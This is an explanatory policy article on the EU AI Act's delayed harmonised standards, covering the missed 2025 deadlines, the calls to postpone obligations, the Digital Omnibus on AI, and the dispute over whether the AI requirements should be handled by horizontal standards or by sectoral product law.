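# How late AI Act standards changed the debate over horizontal and sectoral rules

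## What the standards are for, and why their scope was disputed before the delay

The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, sets requirements for "high-risk" AI, meaning systems that could do significant harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider (the company that develops a system and puts it on the market) must manage risks, use suitable data, keep logs and arrange for human oversight, but the Act contains little detail on how to do this. That detail belongs in technical standards, which companies, researchers and other interested parties write by consensus in standards bodies. Views differed on how general the standards should be. Horizontal standards apply to high-risk AI in every sector, while sectoral or "vertical" standards apply to one kind of product or use, such as machinery or medical devices.

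As of early December 2026, only one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, has completed the whole process. The European Commission's decision on it appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 14 October (Digital Policy Alert, *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*). The other main European standards are still drafts. Their drafters missed two deadlines in 2025, and the European Parliament and Council gave the delay as one reason for amending the Act in July 2026 through the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

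### Two routes into the high-risk category

Annex III of the Act lists uses such as hiring, credit scoring, education and critical infrastructure. AI for one of these uses is high-risk unless it poses no significant risk of harm. Annex I lists EU product laws. AI is also high-risk if it is a product covered by one of those laws, or a safety component of such a product, and the law requires a conformity assessment by an outside body. In a conformity assessment, the maker or an outside body checks that a product meets the law before it is sold. Governments designate the outside bodies, which are called notified bodies.

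Whether an AI system already falls under a product law matters for the whole dispute. A program that ranks job applicants has no product law of its own, but software that guides a surgical instrument already falls under the Medical Device Regulation, and its maker works with medical standards and notified bodies.

Annex I of the AI Act has two sections. The Act applies directly to products in Section A, such as medical devices, so their makers have to satisfy both the Act and the product's own law. Most of the Act does not apply directly to products in Section B, such as cars, aircraft and trains. Their makers will face its requirements only once the EU has written equivalents into the sector's own law, often through delegated acts, which are secondary legislation that the Commission adopts under a power in an existing law. Legislators moved machinery from Section A to Section B in July 2026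 (discussed in *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*).

### From a legal requirement to a presumption of conformity

Unlike earlier digital laws such as the General Data Protection Regulation, the AI Act takes its method from EU product safety law, as *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* points out. Under this method, legislators write the essential requirements and leave the technical means of meeting them to standards.

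Article 9 of the AI Act, for example, requires providers to run a risk management system. Before anyone drafts a standard for this, the Commission issues a standardisation request, its formal order for standards. It issued the request for the AI Act, numbered M/593, on 22 May 2023. CEN and CENELEC, two of the three European standards bodies, could have refused the request but accepted it. JTC 21, a joint committee they had set up in June 2021, is responsible for the drafting.

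Experts join JTC 21 through their national standards bodies. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025) reports more than 300 experts from over 20 member states and describes large companies as the dominant influence, with American technology and consulting firms often in the majority. European Commission officials attend as observers and counsellors but, according to the Commission's guidance, take no part in the drafting.

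A finished draft goes out for public enquiry. Anyone in a country with a CEN-CENELEC member can comment, even if they do not belong to the national standards body, according to the European Trade Union Confederation's (ETUC) *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The national bodies also vote, and a draft needs enough votes in favour both by number of bodies and by weighted population. The quality management standard fell short on both counts in an enquiry that closed in January 2026 and drew 1,288 comments, according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026). After JTC 21 had dealt with the comments, the national bodies approved the text in a formal vote that closed on 11 June, the date given in iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). Kilian and colleagues cite a median of 28.5 months between a request and a finished European standard, so a long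 wait is normal.

A European standard that CEN or CENELEC writes at the Commission's request is called a harmonised standard. It has no special legal effect until the Commission has checked that its content matches the Act and published its reference in the Official Journal. After that, the standard can give a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must treat a product that follows it as meeting the legal requirements it covers, unless they can prove otherwise. An annex in each standard shows which articles of the Act its clauses cover, and a provider must find another way to meet any requirements the standard leaves out.

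Providers may ignore the standards and prove compliance in other ways, such as with legal and technical expert opinions. The Commission can also adopt technical rules, called common specifications, when suitable harmonised standards are missing. Kilian and colleagues doubt that providers have much choice in practice, because expert opinions are expensive and an authority may come to treat any departure from the standard as a sign that something is wrong.

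### Two questions that people tend to merge

People who ask for "sectoral rules" may want separate standards for each sector, such as one for medical AI instead of one for all high-risk AI. Or they may want to move the requirements into sectoral law, so that medical device law, instead of the AI Act, would contain the AI requirements for medical devices. Either change can be made without the other, so there are four possible combinations.

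| | The AI Act carries the AI requirements | The product's own law carries them |
|---|---|---|
| **Generic text** | A maker of surgical AI follows the general AI risk management standard to meet Article 9 | Aviation law takes over the Act's requirements, and aircraft makers may meet them with the same general standard |
| **Sector-specific text** | JTC 21 writes a supplement for medical imaging, and following it counts towards compliance with the Act | Vehicle rules take over the requirements, and car makers meet them with an automotive AI standard |

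The aviation example is hypothetical, but the design of Section B does not exclude it. The automotive example is closer to practice, since Kilian and colleagues say the next version of ISO/PAS 8800, an existing specification on AI safety in road vehicles, could include the Act's high-risk requirements.

Arguments about the text of a standard do not settle how the law should treat a sector. If a general accuracy standard is too vague to help a maker of X-ray software, that is a reason to write something specific to X-ray software, but not yet a reason to take medical devices out of Section A. Conversely, a manufacturer that objects to answering to two laws at once would gain little from a better standard under one of them.

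### What the Commission asked for

The text of the Commission's 2023 request, M/593, left room for both horizontal and sectoral standards. Kilian and colleagues, citing Annex II, note that the Commission was considering additional vertical specifications for certain sectors. In June 2025 the Commission replaced M/593 with M/613, set out in the *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025). The Commission changed the deadline and adapted the wording to the final Act, but stated that the scope, deliverables and technical content should remain those of 2023.

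Under M/613, standards "may" contain vertical specifications, "notwithstanding the horizontal nature" of the Act, but they do not have to. JTC 21 must cover a range of technical solutions from which a manufacturer can choose, even where it cannot consider every intended purpose. According to the general part of the annex, there are specific requirements for vertical specifications on human oversight and accuracy, but only the accuracy section contains any. Standards on accuracy are to include, "where justified", metrics for certain AI systems in light of their purpose. The section on human oversight only instructs JTC 21 to cover all of Article 14. JTC 21 therefore had little guidance for writing sector-specific specifications, even in the two fields that the Commission singled out.

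Consistency with existing sectoral standards, by contrast, is compulsory. Article 40 of the Act, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 40 AI Act Harmonised standards and standardisation deliverables*, requires the Commission to request standards that are consistent with those for Annex I products. In M/613 the Commission extended this to future sectoral standards. It argued that the hazards the AI Act addresses concern different aspects from those in product law, so the AI standards should complement the product standards. Where that premise fails because a product law already covers an AI hazard, a second standard on the same hazard adds paperwork even if the two are consistent.

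The request covers ten areas. The table lists the main planned documents for each, following the mapping by Kilian and colleagues. The draft numbers come from catalogue entries such as iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* and *prEN 18282*. The prefix "prEN" marks a draft European standard.

| Area | Article of the AI Act | Main planned standards |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | 9 | prEN 18228, AI risk management |
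| Data governance and quality | 10 | Quality and governance of datasets; managing bias |
| Record keeping | 12 | prEN 18229-1, AI trustworthiness framework, part on logging; ISO/IEC 24970 |
| Transparency | 13 | AI trustworthiness framework; ISO/IEC 12792 |
| Human oversight | 14 | AI trustworthiness framework |
| Accuracy | 15 | AI trustworthiness framework; evaluation methods for computer vision and for language processing |
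| Robustness | 15 | AI trustworthiness framework; ISO/IEC 24029 series |
| Cybersecurity | 15 | prEN 18282, cybersecurity specifications |
| Quality management | 17 | EN 18286 |
| Conformity assessment | 43 | AI conformity assessment framework |

Technical documentation (Article 11) has no standard of its own, and the Commission wanted the other standards to cover it, particularly the one on quality management. None of the titles names an industry. The most specialised entry is in the accuracy row, which includes computer vision, a technique that factories and hospitals may both use.

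### Risk management for a hiring tool and a surgical device

The draft risk management standard shows how much a generic text can specify. It sets out a process, summarised in StandICT.eu's *prEN 18228 AI Risk Management*, in which, throughout the system's life, the provider identifies hazards, estimates and evaluates the risks, controls them, and monitors whether the controls work. The process covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but not risks to the provider's own business.

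A single document can prescribe the same risk-management steps for very different AI products, along with the definition of risk behind them and the records that an assessor will want to see. For example, a company that sells a tool for ranking job applicants might identify the hazard that it marks down people with career breaks, and so disadvantages mothers. A company that sells software for guiding a surgical instrument might identify the hazard that it mistakes a nerve for other tissue. Each company estimates how likely and how severe the harm is, introduces a control, tests it, and keeps monitoring the product after sale. The control could be a change to the training data for the hiring tool and an automatic stop for the surgical software.

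A horizontal standard cannot easily set the level at which a risk becomes acceptable, such as the tolerable gap in selection rates in hiring or the tolerable number of nerve injuries per ten thousand operations. According to the scope in *AI Risk Management*, the project entry from the German standards body DIN, the draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but contains no acceptable levels. Surgeons can at least compare the injury rates of the same operation with and without the software, but recruiters have no equally obvious baseline for fairness.

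This supports sectoral standards less than it seems to, because ISO 14971, the risk management standard that medical device makers already use, also requires the manufacturer to set the criteria and does not specify the levels. Writing for one sector makes agreement on thresholds possible but does not guarantee it. *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union* (Bisconti and Galisai, 2026) later proposed dividing the work between horizontal standards for process and evidence and sectoral profiles for thresholds and acceptance criteria.

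### The arguments in 2024 and early 2025

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service, argued for horizontal standards in 2024. Its *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* called for requirements that apply across sectors "to the extent possible", with additions for particular sectors or types of system "when necessary". The researchers expected a small number of standards, mostly new European ones, to contain the core requirements, out of the 37 standardisation activities JTC 21 was then considering. International standards could not fill that role alone, because they tend to protect the aims of the organisation using AI and give less attention to the people the AI affects.

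The researchers conceded that for logging, human oversight, accuracy and robustness, a standard may not be able to prescribe the right measures for every system. They proposed standardising how providers choose those measures instead. A standard on accuracy, for instance, would specify how providers should select a metric and a threshold, how to measure against it, and what evidence to keep. This approach is reasonable if an assessor can use the standard alone to tell a good choice from a bad one. But the researchers warned that an excessive number of requirements would be "highly counterproductive", especially if those requirements were too abstract or open, and they gave no worked example to show that a horizontal standard can be concrete enough.

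Kilian, Jäck and Ebel interviewed 23 organisations that develop AI in the EU, with between 5 and 4,000 staff, in fields from medical technology and manufacturing to finance, education and law. Participants included the French model developer Mistral and Helsing, a defence company, although the Act largely excludes defence. They also analysed JTC 21's work programme. *Making digital regulation work*, a summary on the OECD's AI policy site, names the German AI Association (KI Bundesverband) and the General Catalyst Institute as the organisations behind the study. The association also presents it on its own page, *Study on European AI Standards*. Neither organisation is neutral, since one represents AI companies and the other belongs to a venture capital firm. Kilian also runs a company that tests AI. The sample is small and the study reports most findings as "the majority" or "several" without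 a count, so it is better evidence of what companies worried about than of how common each worry was.

Companies' worries varied by sector. Larger healthcare companies could build on their experience with medical device law, but even experienced ones had trouble fitting the AI Act's requirements to that law, especially when a product combined image analysis with a language model. Manufacturers expected the new standards to resemble the quality and risk standards they already used, but worried about the work of documenting AI decisions on fast production lines. A legal technology company could not see how to reconcile logging duties with professional secrecy rules that differ between member states. Financial technology companies feared that overly prescriptive requirements would favour established institutions. Education companies had no earlier experience with regulation or technical standards.

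This partly supports the case for sectoral rules, since companies already covered by a sectoral regime were coping better. But the education companies are a problem for any purely sectoral plan because their uses of AI, like much of Annex III, have no body of product standards to which the AI requirements could be added. Without a horizontal standard, they would need a new sectoral one, which nobody had started to write.

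Other complaints were unrelated to sector. Interviewees estimated that a single technical standard takes about 12 months to implement, and JTC 21 was planning about 35 standards. Some expected to spend €100,000 a year on compliance staff, and legal technology companies reported annual costs of €200,000 to €300,000. Few of the 23 took an active part in the standards work.

Kilian and colleagues asked for far fewer standards, free access to them, money to help small companies take part in the committees, and guidance with examples for each sector. They favoured standards that set a target and leave the method open, which would ease the fear of prescriptive rules but would again raise the question of who sets the target for each use. They also wanted standards bodies to align existing sectoral standards with the Act. In one sentence they went further and suggested adapting existing regulatory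 frameworks to include AI requirements instead of creating new laws or standards. They did not propose moving any product out of Section A, and the only change they recommended to the Act itself was to delay the high-risk requirements by at least 12 months.

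## The missed deadlines of 2025 and the calls to stop the clock

The Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC to deliver the standards by April 2025, then, in a replacement request, by 31 August 2025. They missed both dates, and by October they were aiming for the last quarter of 2026. The high-risk requirements were due to apply to Annex III systems from August 2026 and to Annex I products a year later, so makers of Annex III systems would probably have to comply before the standards existed. Companies and governments responded with calls to "stop the clock", meaning to postpone obligations that were already law but did not yet apply.

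### How the deadlines slipped

CEN and CENELEC had reported "significant delays" as early as September 2024, as the European Commission acknowledged in M/613. The Commission drafted an extension from April to August 2025 in its *Draft standardisation request amending implementing decision C(2023)3215* (2025), dated 14 January 2025, when the new deadline was still more than seven months away. But it did not adopt the extension until 23 June, when the April deadline had passed and the new one was ten weeks away. By then the standards bodies had said publicly that they would miss the August deadline. *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act* (Kroet, 2025) reported on 16 April that the work would run into 2026.

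On 23 September, JTC 21's secretariat told member state officials to expect the first standards in the third or fourth quarter of 2026. Its slides, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), give the new deadline as August 2026, a year later than the date in M/613. By November, the quality management draft was the only one of JTC 21's own main texts to have reached public enquiry, according to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025). The risk management group was still working through requests to reconsider parts of its text, and the group on datasets and bias did not expect working drafts before December.

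According to *Making digital regulation work*, the earlier timetable would have left providers about six months to apply the standards, at most half the time they needed. The new timetable left makers of Annex III systems no time to apply them.

The April 2025 deadline came 23 months after the original request, and the August 2025 deadline came 27 months after it. The median European standard takes 28.5 months, so a sectoral committee with the same deadlines would probably have missed them too.

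### Would sectoral standards have been faster?

The people writing the standards gave several reasons for the delay, including the novelty of the subject. The standards expert Adam Leon Smith wrote that in some areas the regulator was asking for standards where no state of the art existed. A committee for medical devices would have had the same problem. It could have taken its risk management process from ISO 14971, but it would still have had to decide how to test a diagnostic model for bias, or what a doctor needs to know to overrule it. Its narrower task might have saved time. A committee for hiring or education would have had no equivalent of ISO 14971 to start from.

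The size of JTC 21 is a better argument for the sectoral side. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Smith described a committee of hundreds of experts from 35 countries and called it the largest and most inclusive that anyone in the field had seen. Many of the experts had never drafted a standard, according to the secretariat's slides. Committees for machinery or medical devices would have been smaller, with more experienced drafters. But Smith also blamed the standards bodies' limited resources, and a dozen committees would have had to share the same staff and the same few people who know both AI and standards.

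A smaller committee would not necessarily agree faster. Some of the disputes in JTC 21 were about working methods, participation rules and governance, which can divide any committee. Others were about substance, above all bias, a concept that even technical experts still contest, as *Standardised bias?* points out. A sectoral committee would avoid arguments between industries, but manufacturers and consumer groups could still disagree about how much unequal treatment to tolerate.

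JTC 21 also had few international standards it could adopt for the core requirements. ETUC reported that most of the 11 AI documents CEN and CENELEC had published by June 2025 came from the international bodies ISO and IEC, but they included basic texts such as one on terminology. M/613 allows a harmonised standard to build on an international one only if the two are compatible in purpose and approach. Sectoral drafters working under the AI Act would have faced the same condition, and they had little to adopt because international work on AI in healthcare and finance was still at the stage of defining terms and listing standards the sectors might need.

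Standards have also been late under existing sectoral regimes. Smith's examples include medical devices, machinery, and the cybersecurity of radio equipment, where nearly all manufacturers had to plan for an expensive outside assessment until the standards arrived in 2025. The revision of a cement standard has taken more than a decade. The Commission did not request standards for the 2023 Machinery Regulation until January 2025 (European Commission, *Commission Implementing Decision of 20.1.2025 on a standardisation request*, 2025). Smith was looking for cases of delay, so the list does not show how often sectoral standards are late, but it does show that a sectoral approach does not guarantee standards on time. Anyone who switched to sectoral standards in 2025 would also have been starting two years after JTC 21.

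### The October 2025 measures

CEN and CENELEC tried to make up time by changing their procedures. On 30 September their Technical Board, which oversees the standards programme, stopped registering new JTC 21 proposals that had no direct link to the Commission's request, M/613. The freeze was to last until the responsible working groups had dealt with the comments from public enquiry. M/613 permits sector-specific specifications, so the freeze did not block all sectoral work, but proposals for sectoral standards outside the request would have had to wait.

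At its meeting of 14–16 October, the Board went further and asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, on trustworthiness, datasets and bias. The regular working groups would then see these drafts "for information and final comments". The Board also allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish a draft directly after a positive enquiry, without the formal vote that normally follows.

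Many of the specialists involved objected strongly. Bertuzzi (2025) reported on 22 October, in *European standard-setters to hand delayed AI standards to selected experts*, that critics considered the decision a breach of the bodies' internal rules. The next day, the leaders of several standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). They considered using handpicked experts contrary to the core principles of standardisation.

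In their reply, *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, CEN and CENELEC called the step exceptional and temporary. They said every draft would still go to the working groups and then to a public enquiry open to all national members and stakeholders. That answers the charge of secrecy better than the charge about consensus. If the formal vote is skipped, JTC 21 addresses the enquiry comments only in the next version of the standard, which it is to start work on immediately after publication. A company could therefore spend a year implementing a text that JTC 21 was already revising. In *Speed vs Safety* (2025), the law firm CMS advised its clients to expect such early revisions.

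JTC 21's chair drew up an implementation plan that took the experts' concerns into account. The option of skipping the vote made no difference to EN 18286 because its draft failed at the enquiry stage.

### Who asked for more time

Governments were among the first to call for a pause. Poland chaired the Council of the EU, where the member states' ministers meet, in the first half of 2025. On 6 June its state secretary for digital affairs, Dariusz Standerski, promoted a mechanism to pause or postpone certain parts of the Act, according to Agence Europe's *Henna Virkkunen does not rule out delay in implementation of certain parts*. Two days earlier the law firm DLA Piper (2025), citing press reports, had described the plan as a pause until technical standards were ready. Germany's digital minister was also "very open" to longer deadlines because of the missing standards, according to Table.Media's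 *AI Act* (2025).

Denmark took over the Council presidency in July and kept pushing for a pause. Its digital minister, Caroline Stage Olsen, asked on 10 October what the point of the rules was if companies could not comply with them, and added, "It's our fault if we're not ready". Stieffatre, in *Danish Presidency of Council of EU still pushing for regulatory pause*, listed the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Portugal as supporters of a partial pause.

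The business letters differed in length of delay and in scope:

- CCIA Europe, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta, called on 26 June for a halt "until all the missing elements are in place", as Stieffatre, in *AI Act*, reported. It named no end date.
- The heads of about 50 companies and associations asked on 3 July for a two-year "clock-stop". RCR Wireless' *Major European enterprises urge EU to ‘stop the clock’ on AI Act* lists Airbus, ASML, Mercedes-Benz, Mistral, Philips and Siemens Energy among the signatories, along with the German AI Association, one of the organisations behind the study by Kilian and colleagues.
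- Small technology companies, in the European DIGITAL SME Alliance's *Help Europe Lead in AI*, asked for a delay of the high-risk obligations until at least August 2027, and in any case until six months after the standards, guidance and regulatory sandboxes (supervised test environments) were ready.

The chief executives wanted their pause to cover general-purpose AI models as well as high-risk systems. The late standards did not justify including general-purpose models, because JTC 21 was writing standards only for high-risk AI. Providers of general-purpose models were waiting for a separate, voluntary code of practice. The small companies limited their request to the high-risk obligations, and their argument was more relevant to the late standards. They argued that a large company can pay lawyers to find another way of proving compliance, but a small one has no other clear way to do it.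 Their figures are less reliable. They wrote that the Act required 45 standards, of which 15 had appeared, but Smith has warned that even counts of 40 are wrong.

None of these three groups asked for sectoral treatment in its letter. The chief executives complained of "overlapping" rules and hoped to use the two years for "further simplification", which could include sectoral changes, but they did not name any. Roland Busch, the head of Siemens, did not sign the chief executives' letter. He and SAP's chief executive, Christian Klein, called instead for a fundamental revision of the EU's AI rules, and Busch complained that the Act overlapped with existing law, according to osna.fm's *EU AI Rules Need a Reboot, Say Tech Giants*.

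### DIGITALEUROPE's sectoral proposal

The clearest sectoral demand came on 4 June 2025, a month before the chief executives' letter, when DIGITALEUROPE, a trade association for the digital industry, published its *Digital simplification package*. The paper proposed merging the two sections of Annex I and extending the Section B route to every product in the annex, including machinery, medical devices and radio equipment.

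DIGITALEUROPE argued that the AI standards were taking longer and proving more complex than planned, and that manufacturers did not know whether the new standards would fit with those they already followed or contradict them. It also considered notified bodies neither clearly authorised nor equipped to check AI requirements under the existing product laws. Only about 20 of the 44 notified bodies for medical devices planned to apply for the additional AI role.

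Only the complaint about slowness depends on the delay. Even if JTC 21 had delivered every standard in April 2025, manufacturers could still have faced conflicting standards, and medical device makers could still have had too few notified bodies. The delay also seems to add little to the case for sectoral rules. It was worst for Annex III systems such as hiring tools, which mostly have no product law to move into, while manufacturers of Annex I products had until August 2027.

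The association wanted sectoral law built on largely common standards, not a separate set of technical rules for each sector. Sectoral measures were never to go beyond the AI Act, and all sectors were to keep one definition of the state of the art.

DIGITALEUROPE took its model for the sectoral demand from the Act itself, in which legislators had already chosen the Section B route for cars and aircraft in 2024. The delay gave the association a further argument for extending that route, and the Commission's planned simplification package gave it an occasion to ask, but the idea came from neither. The paper's date does not prove that the demand is older than the delay. The paper came before the August deadline and the summer's letters, but by 4 June the April deadline had passed and the standards bodies had announced that they would miss August too.

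DIGITALEUROPE also asked for more time. It proposed that each high-risk requirement apply only 12 months after the relevant standard appeared, and that the Commission lose its power to adopt common specifications, which could have substituted for a missing standard. Anyone who slowed down a standard could then have postponed the requirements that depended on it. Companies are heavily represented in JTC 21, which drafts the standards, so some of its members would have had a reason not to hurry.

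### Opposition, and the Commission's change of position

Consumer and civil rights groups said industry was mainly responsible for the late standards it was complaining about. They made the claim in EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025), dated 9 July and signed by 43 organisations, including the digital rights network EDRi, the consumer organisation BEUC and Amnesty International, and by nine individuals. They cited research by Corporate Europe Observatory, another signatory, as evidence of industry's influence on the process. But evidence of influence does not show that companies delayed the standards, and the letter gave no example of a draft that companies had held up.

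They warned more strongly about reopening the Act. The Act sets the dates, so delaying them requires an amendment, and a proposal to amend the dates can include other changes. The signatories said the Commission's first "omnibus", on corporate sustainability, had gone far beyond simplification. In September, Agence Europe's *NGOs and civil society urge European Commission not to postpone implementation* reported a similar appeal from 31 organisations.

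The Commission had first looked for a solution that kept the deadlines. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* reported that in April 2025 its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it might offer "temporary alternative solutions" if the standards were late, and stressed that they were not mandatory. On 6 June Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said she did not rule out postponing parts of the Act. A few weeks later she promised a decision by late August, according to IAPP's *A view from Brussels*.

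Regnier then announced at the European Commission's *Midday press briefing from 04/07/2025* (2025) that there would be no "stop the clock", no grace period and no pause. He explained that the dates were in the Act and the Commission had to enforce them. This correctly described the existing law, but the Commission can always propose to change it.

By September the refusals had become narrower. On 16 September Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, called for a pause while the EU assessed the drawbacks of the rules (Kroet and Genovese, 2025, *Draghi calls for pause to AI Act to gauge risks*). Six days later a Commission director, Yvo Volman, told members of the European Parliament that an "overall moratorium" was not being considered. He avoided their question about a partial pause, according to IAPP's *European Commission outlines digital simplification plans at LIBE meeting*. By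 the end of the month the Commission was leaving open the possibility of a pause, and one proposal would have delayed the high-risk rules by up to a year, according to the Warsaw School of Economics (SGH, 2025).

The commissioners did not all agree on stopping the clock. Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, said on 30 September that she did not support it, according to CADE's *European competition chief says she does not support ‘stop-the-clock’ moves*. On 10 October Virkkunen still seemed reluctant to reopen the question, but on 19 November the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk requirements.

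## From a conditional delay to a fight over sectoral law, November 2025 to April 2026

On 19 November 2025, the Commission responded to the late standards with the Digital Omnibus on AI, which mainly proposed later compliance dates. The proposal kept Section A, so makers of machinery, medical devices and radio equipment would still have to comply with the AI Act directly. Over the next five months, industry associations and then the European Parliament tried to use the same bill to move those products into sectoral law.

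### How the conditional delay would have worked

Under the European Commission's draft of Article 113, the high-risk requirements would apply to Annex III systems six months after the Commission formally confirmed that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, and to Annex I products twelve months after. Even if the Commission decided late or never, the requirements would apply no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for Annex I products.

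| Date of the Commission's decision | Annex III systems | Annex I products |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2027 | 1 September 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
| 1 October 2027 | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| No decision | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

If the decision came on 1 March 2027, both waiting periods would end before the backstop dates. With a decision on 1 October 2027, they would run until 1 April 2028 and 1 October 2028, so the requirements would apply from the earlier backstop dates instead. Makers of Annex III systems would then have two months to prepare, not six. A decision after 2 August 2027 would come too late to change when either set of requirements applied. The proposal postponed the requirements by at most 16 months for Annex III systems and 12 months for Annex I products.

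Harmonised standards were only one of the measures that could support a decision. The recitals to the proposed regulation also listed common specifications and Commission guidelines, and the Commission was already preparing guidelines on the high-risk requirements. It could therefore have started the waiting periods before citing any standard. This meant the timetable did not depend on the standards bodies, which had already missed two deadlines. But guidelines give no presumption of conformity, so a decision based on them would have helped companies less than one based on standards.

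### Why the legislators preferred fixed dates

Business groups disagreed about linking the dates to standards. SMEunited, which represents small firms, wanted the dates to depend on standards and official guidance, according to a March 2026 briefing by the European Parliament's research service. Two telecoms associations wanted a full year after the standards, while CCIA Europe preferred fixed dates. The trade association DIGITALEUROPE, in *AI omnibus* (2026), accepted the link in principle but objected that it left key dates to the Commission's judgement, and wanted the two backstops to become the default dates.

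Several governments also wanted fixed dates. In February 2026 Ireland described fixed extensions as essential for legal certainty, according to the Council of the EU's *MS comments on the second Presidency compromise text* (2026). Denmark supported definitive deadlines too, and asked the Commission to publish its guidance on the high-risk requirements at least six months before they applied. Under the conditional mechanism, a company could not have known in early 2026 whether to prepare for the first half of 2027 or for December 2027.

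The Council adopted its negotiating position on 13 March and Parliament followed on 26 March. Both replaced the mechanism with the two backstop dates, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted. Companies lost little, because the requirements would have applied by those dates with or without standards, and the change only removed the chance that they would apply sooner.

### From the health package to Parliament's vote

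On 16 December 2025, four weeks after the omnibus, the Commission reopened the sectoral question by proposing, in a separate health package, to move medical devices and in vitro diagnostics from Section A to Section B. According to DIGITALEUROPE, the Commission considered this the best way to deal with problems between the AI Act and medical device law, a reason that concerns the overlap between the two laws rather than the late standards.

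DIGITALEUROPE treated the health package as a precedent. On 16 February 2026 it repeated its June 2025 demand to extend the Section B route to all Annex I products. It also asked for a separate bill to postpone the requirements, arguing that the missing standards justified a quick postponement while changes to the substance of the Act needed longer scrutiny. EU laws had taken about 20 months on average to pass in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term, but the omnibus had to take effect by August 2026. The association feared that legislators in a hurry would agree on the delay and do little else. The late standards had led to a bill that the sectoral campaign could try to amend, but its deadline limited what the campaign could achieve.

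DIGITALEUROPE separated the two questions, and so accepted that a need for more time does not settle which law should contain the AI requirements. It based its demand for sectoral rules on the same problems as in June 2025, including the slow drafting of standards, and now called them "structural".

On 12 March, 48 associations made the same two demands in DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint industry statement on the AI omnibus* (2026). They represented makers of cars, machinery, medical technology and electronics, among others. Their arguments were about cost and duplication, and they did not mention that the standards were late. They wrote that a small or medium-sized company could face initial costs of up to €319,000 for a high-risk system, a figure from the Commission's impact assessment. They also gave a higher figure of €600,000, which draws on the small interview study by Kilian and colleagues.

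Many manufacturers would probably pay less. ZVEI, the German electrical industry association and one of the signatories, also cites the Commission's estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per product for companies that can build on existing systems, such as those for risk management (*Industrielle KI im KI-Omnibus*, 2026). Medical device makers already need such systems. ZVEI expects the real costs to be higher and points out that industrial AI products sell in small numbers, which raises the cost per unit.

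On 26 March Parliament gave the associations the sectoral change they wanted. Its Amendment 44 deleted Section A and moved all the laws in it to Section B, according to *EU “Digital Omnibus on AI”*, a summary by IPN, a Portuguese innovation institute. Parliament said in its press release that obligations under the AI Act "can be less stringent" for products that sectoral laws already regulate. Industry, by contrast, said it was asking for one compliance procedure instead of two, with every high-risk obligation still in place.

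### The argument from missing standards

DIGITALEUROPE connected the late standards to sectoral law most fully in a reply to its critics, DIGITALEUROPE's *Q&A* (2026), dated 9 April. The argument has four steps:

1. Some product laws require an outside assessment but waive it for makers that follow harmonised standards. Under Article 43(3) of the AI Act, makers of high-risk AI products can use this waiver only if they also follow standards that cover all of the Act's high-risk requirements.
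2. JTC 21's horizontal standards are late and will cover those requirements only in part.
3. Makers who could otherwise assess their own products will therefore need a notified body, and there are too few.
4. If product law contained the AI requirements, sectoral committees could adapt the standards to each kind of product, and makers could assess themselves again.

DIGITALEUROPE reads Article 43(3) correctly. The article's condition is strict enough that a maker of radio equipment with standards for every requirement except data governance would lose the waiver from notified-body assessment. The European Commission kept this condition in its November draft. But the condition affects only products whose own law offers a waiver. The Medical Device Regulation requires a notified body for higher-risk devices whether or not the maker follows standards, so makers of those devices have no waiver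 that late AI standards could remove.

The standards were late, and DIGITALEUROPE predicted that they would also be incomplete, based on a press report about an internal assessment by CEN and CENELEC. With the requirements postponed to August 2028, JTC 21 would have more than two years to close the gaps. The Commission could also close them itself by adopting common specifications, which Article 43(3) allows in place of standards. DIGITALEUROPE had wanted to abolish that power in June 2025.

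Notified bodies were also scarce for reasons unrelated to the standards. Hanane Taidi, director general of the testing and certification trade association TIC Council, told Euronews (2025) that many member states had missed the August 2025 deadline for designating the competent authorities, and that no assessment body could be notified until they did so. In the omnibus, the Commission tried to ease the shortage without changing Section A. It proposed a single application for designation under both the AI Act and a product law, and gave existing notified bodies 18 months to apply.

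DIGITALEUROPE also exaggerated the duplication. In one answer it says that manufacturers must run two assessment procedures which "cannot be merged into one", but in another it explains that under Article 43(3) the AI requirements form part of the product assessment and one notified body may check both. The practical difficulty is finding a body qualified to do so. Moving the AI requirements into product law would not solve this, since someone would still need the expertise to judge training data and human oversight.

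The case for sectoral standards is stronger where two laws use different concepts. When a company updates an AI medical device, it must determine whether the update is a "substantial modification" under the AI Act and whether it is a "significant change" under medical device law. The answers may differ, and a horizontal standard built on the AI Act's terms cannot reconcile them. DIGITALEUROPE sees a similar conflict over risk, because the AI Act requires makers to reduce risks as far as technically feasible, whereas medical device law allows risks that the clinical benefit justifies. Neither conflict is related to the delay, and the second is smaller than the association suggests, because Article 9 of the AI Act also provides for a judgement on whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

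Sectoral standards would also take longer. The Commission would have to adopt delegated acts before requesting the standards, and the sectoral committees would start from JTC 21's texts, which were already late. Suppose the omnibus became law in July 2026, the delegated acts took a year, and each standard took the median of 28.5 months. The first sectoral standards would then appear near the end of 2029, more than a year after the requirements were due to apply under Section A. DIGITALEUROPE called any extra time "negligible" but gave no timetable.

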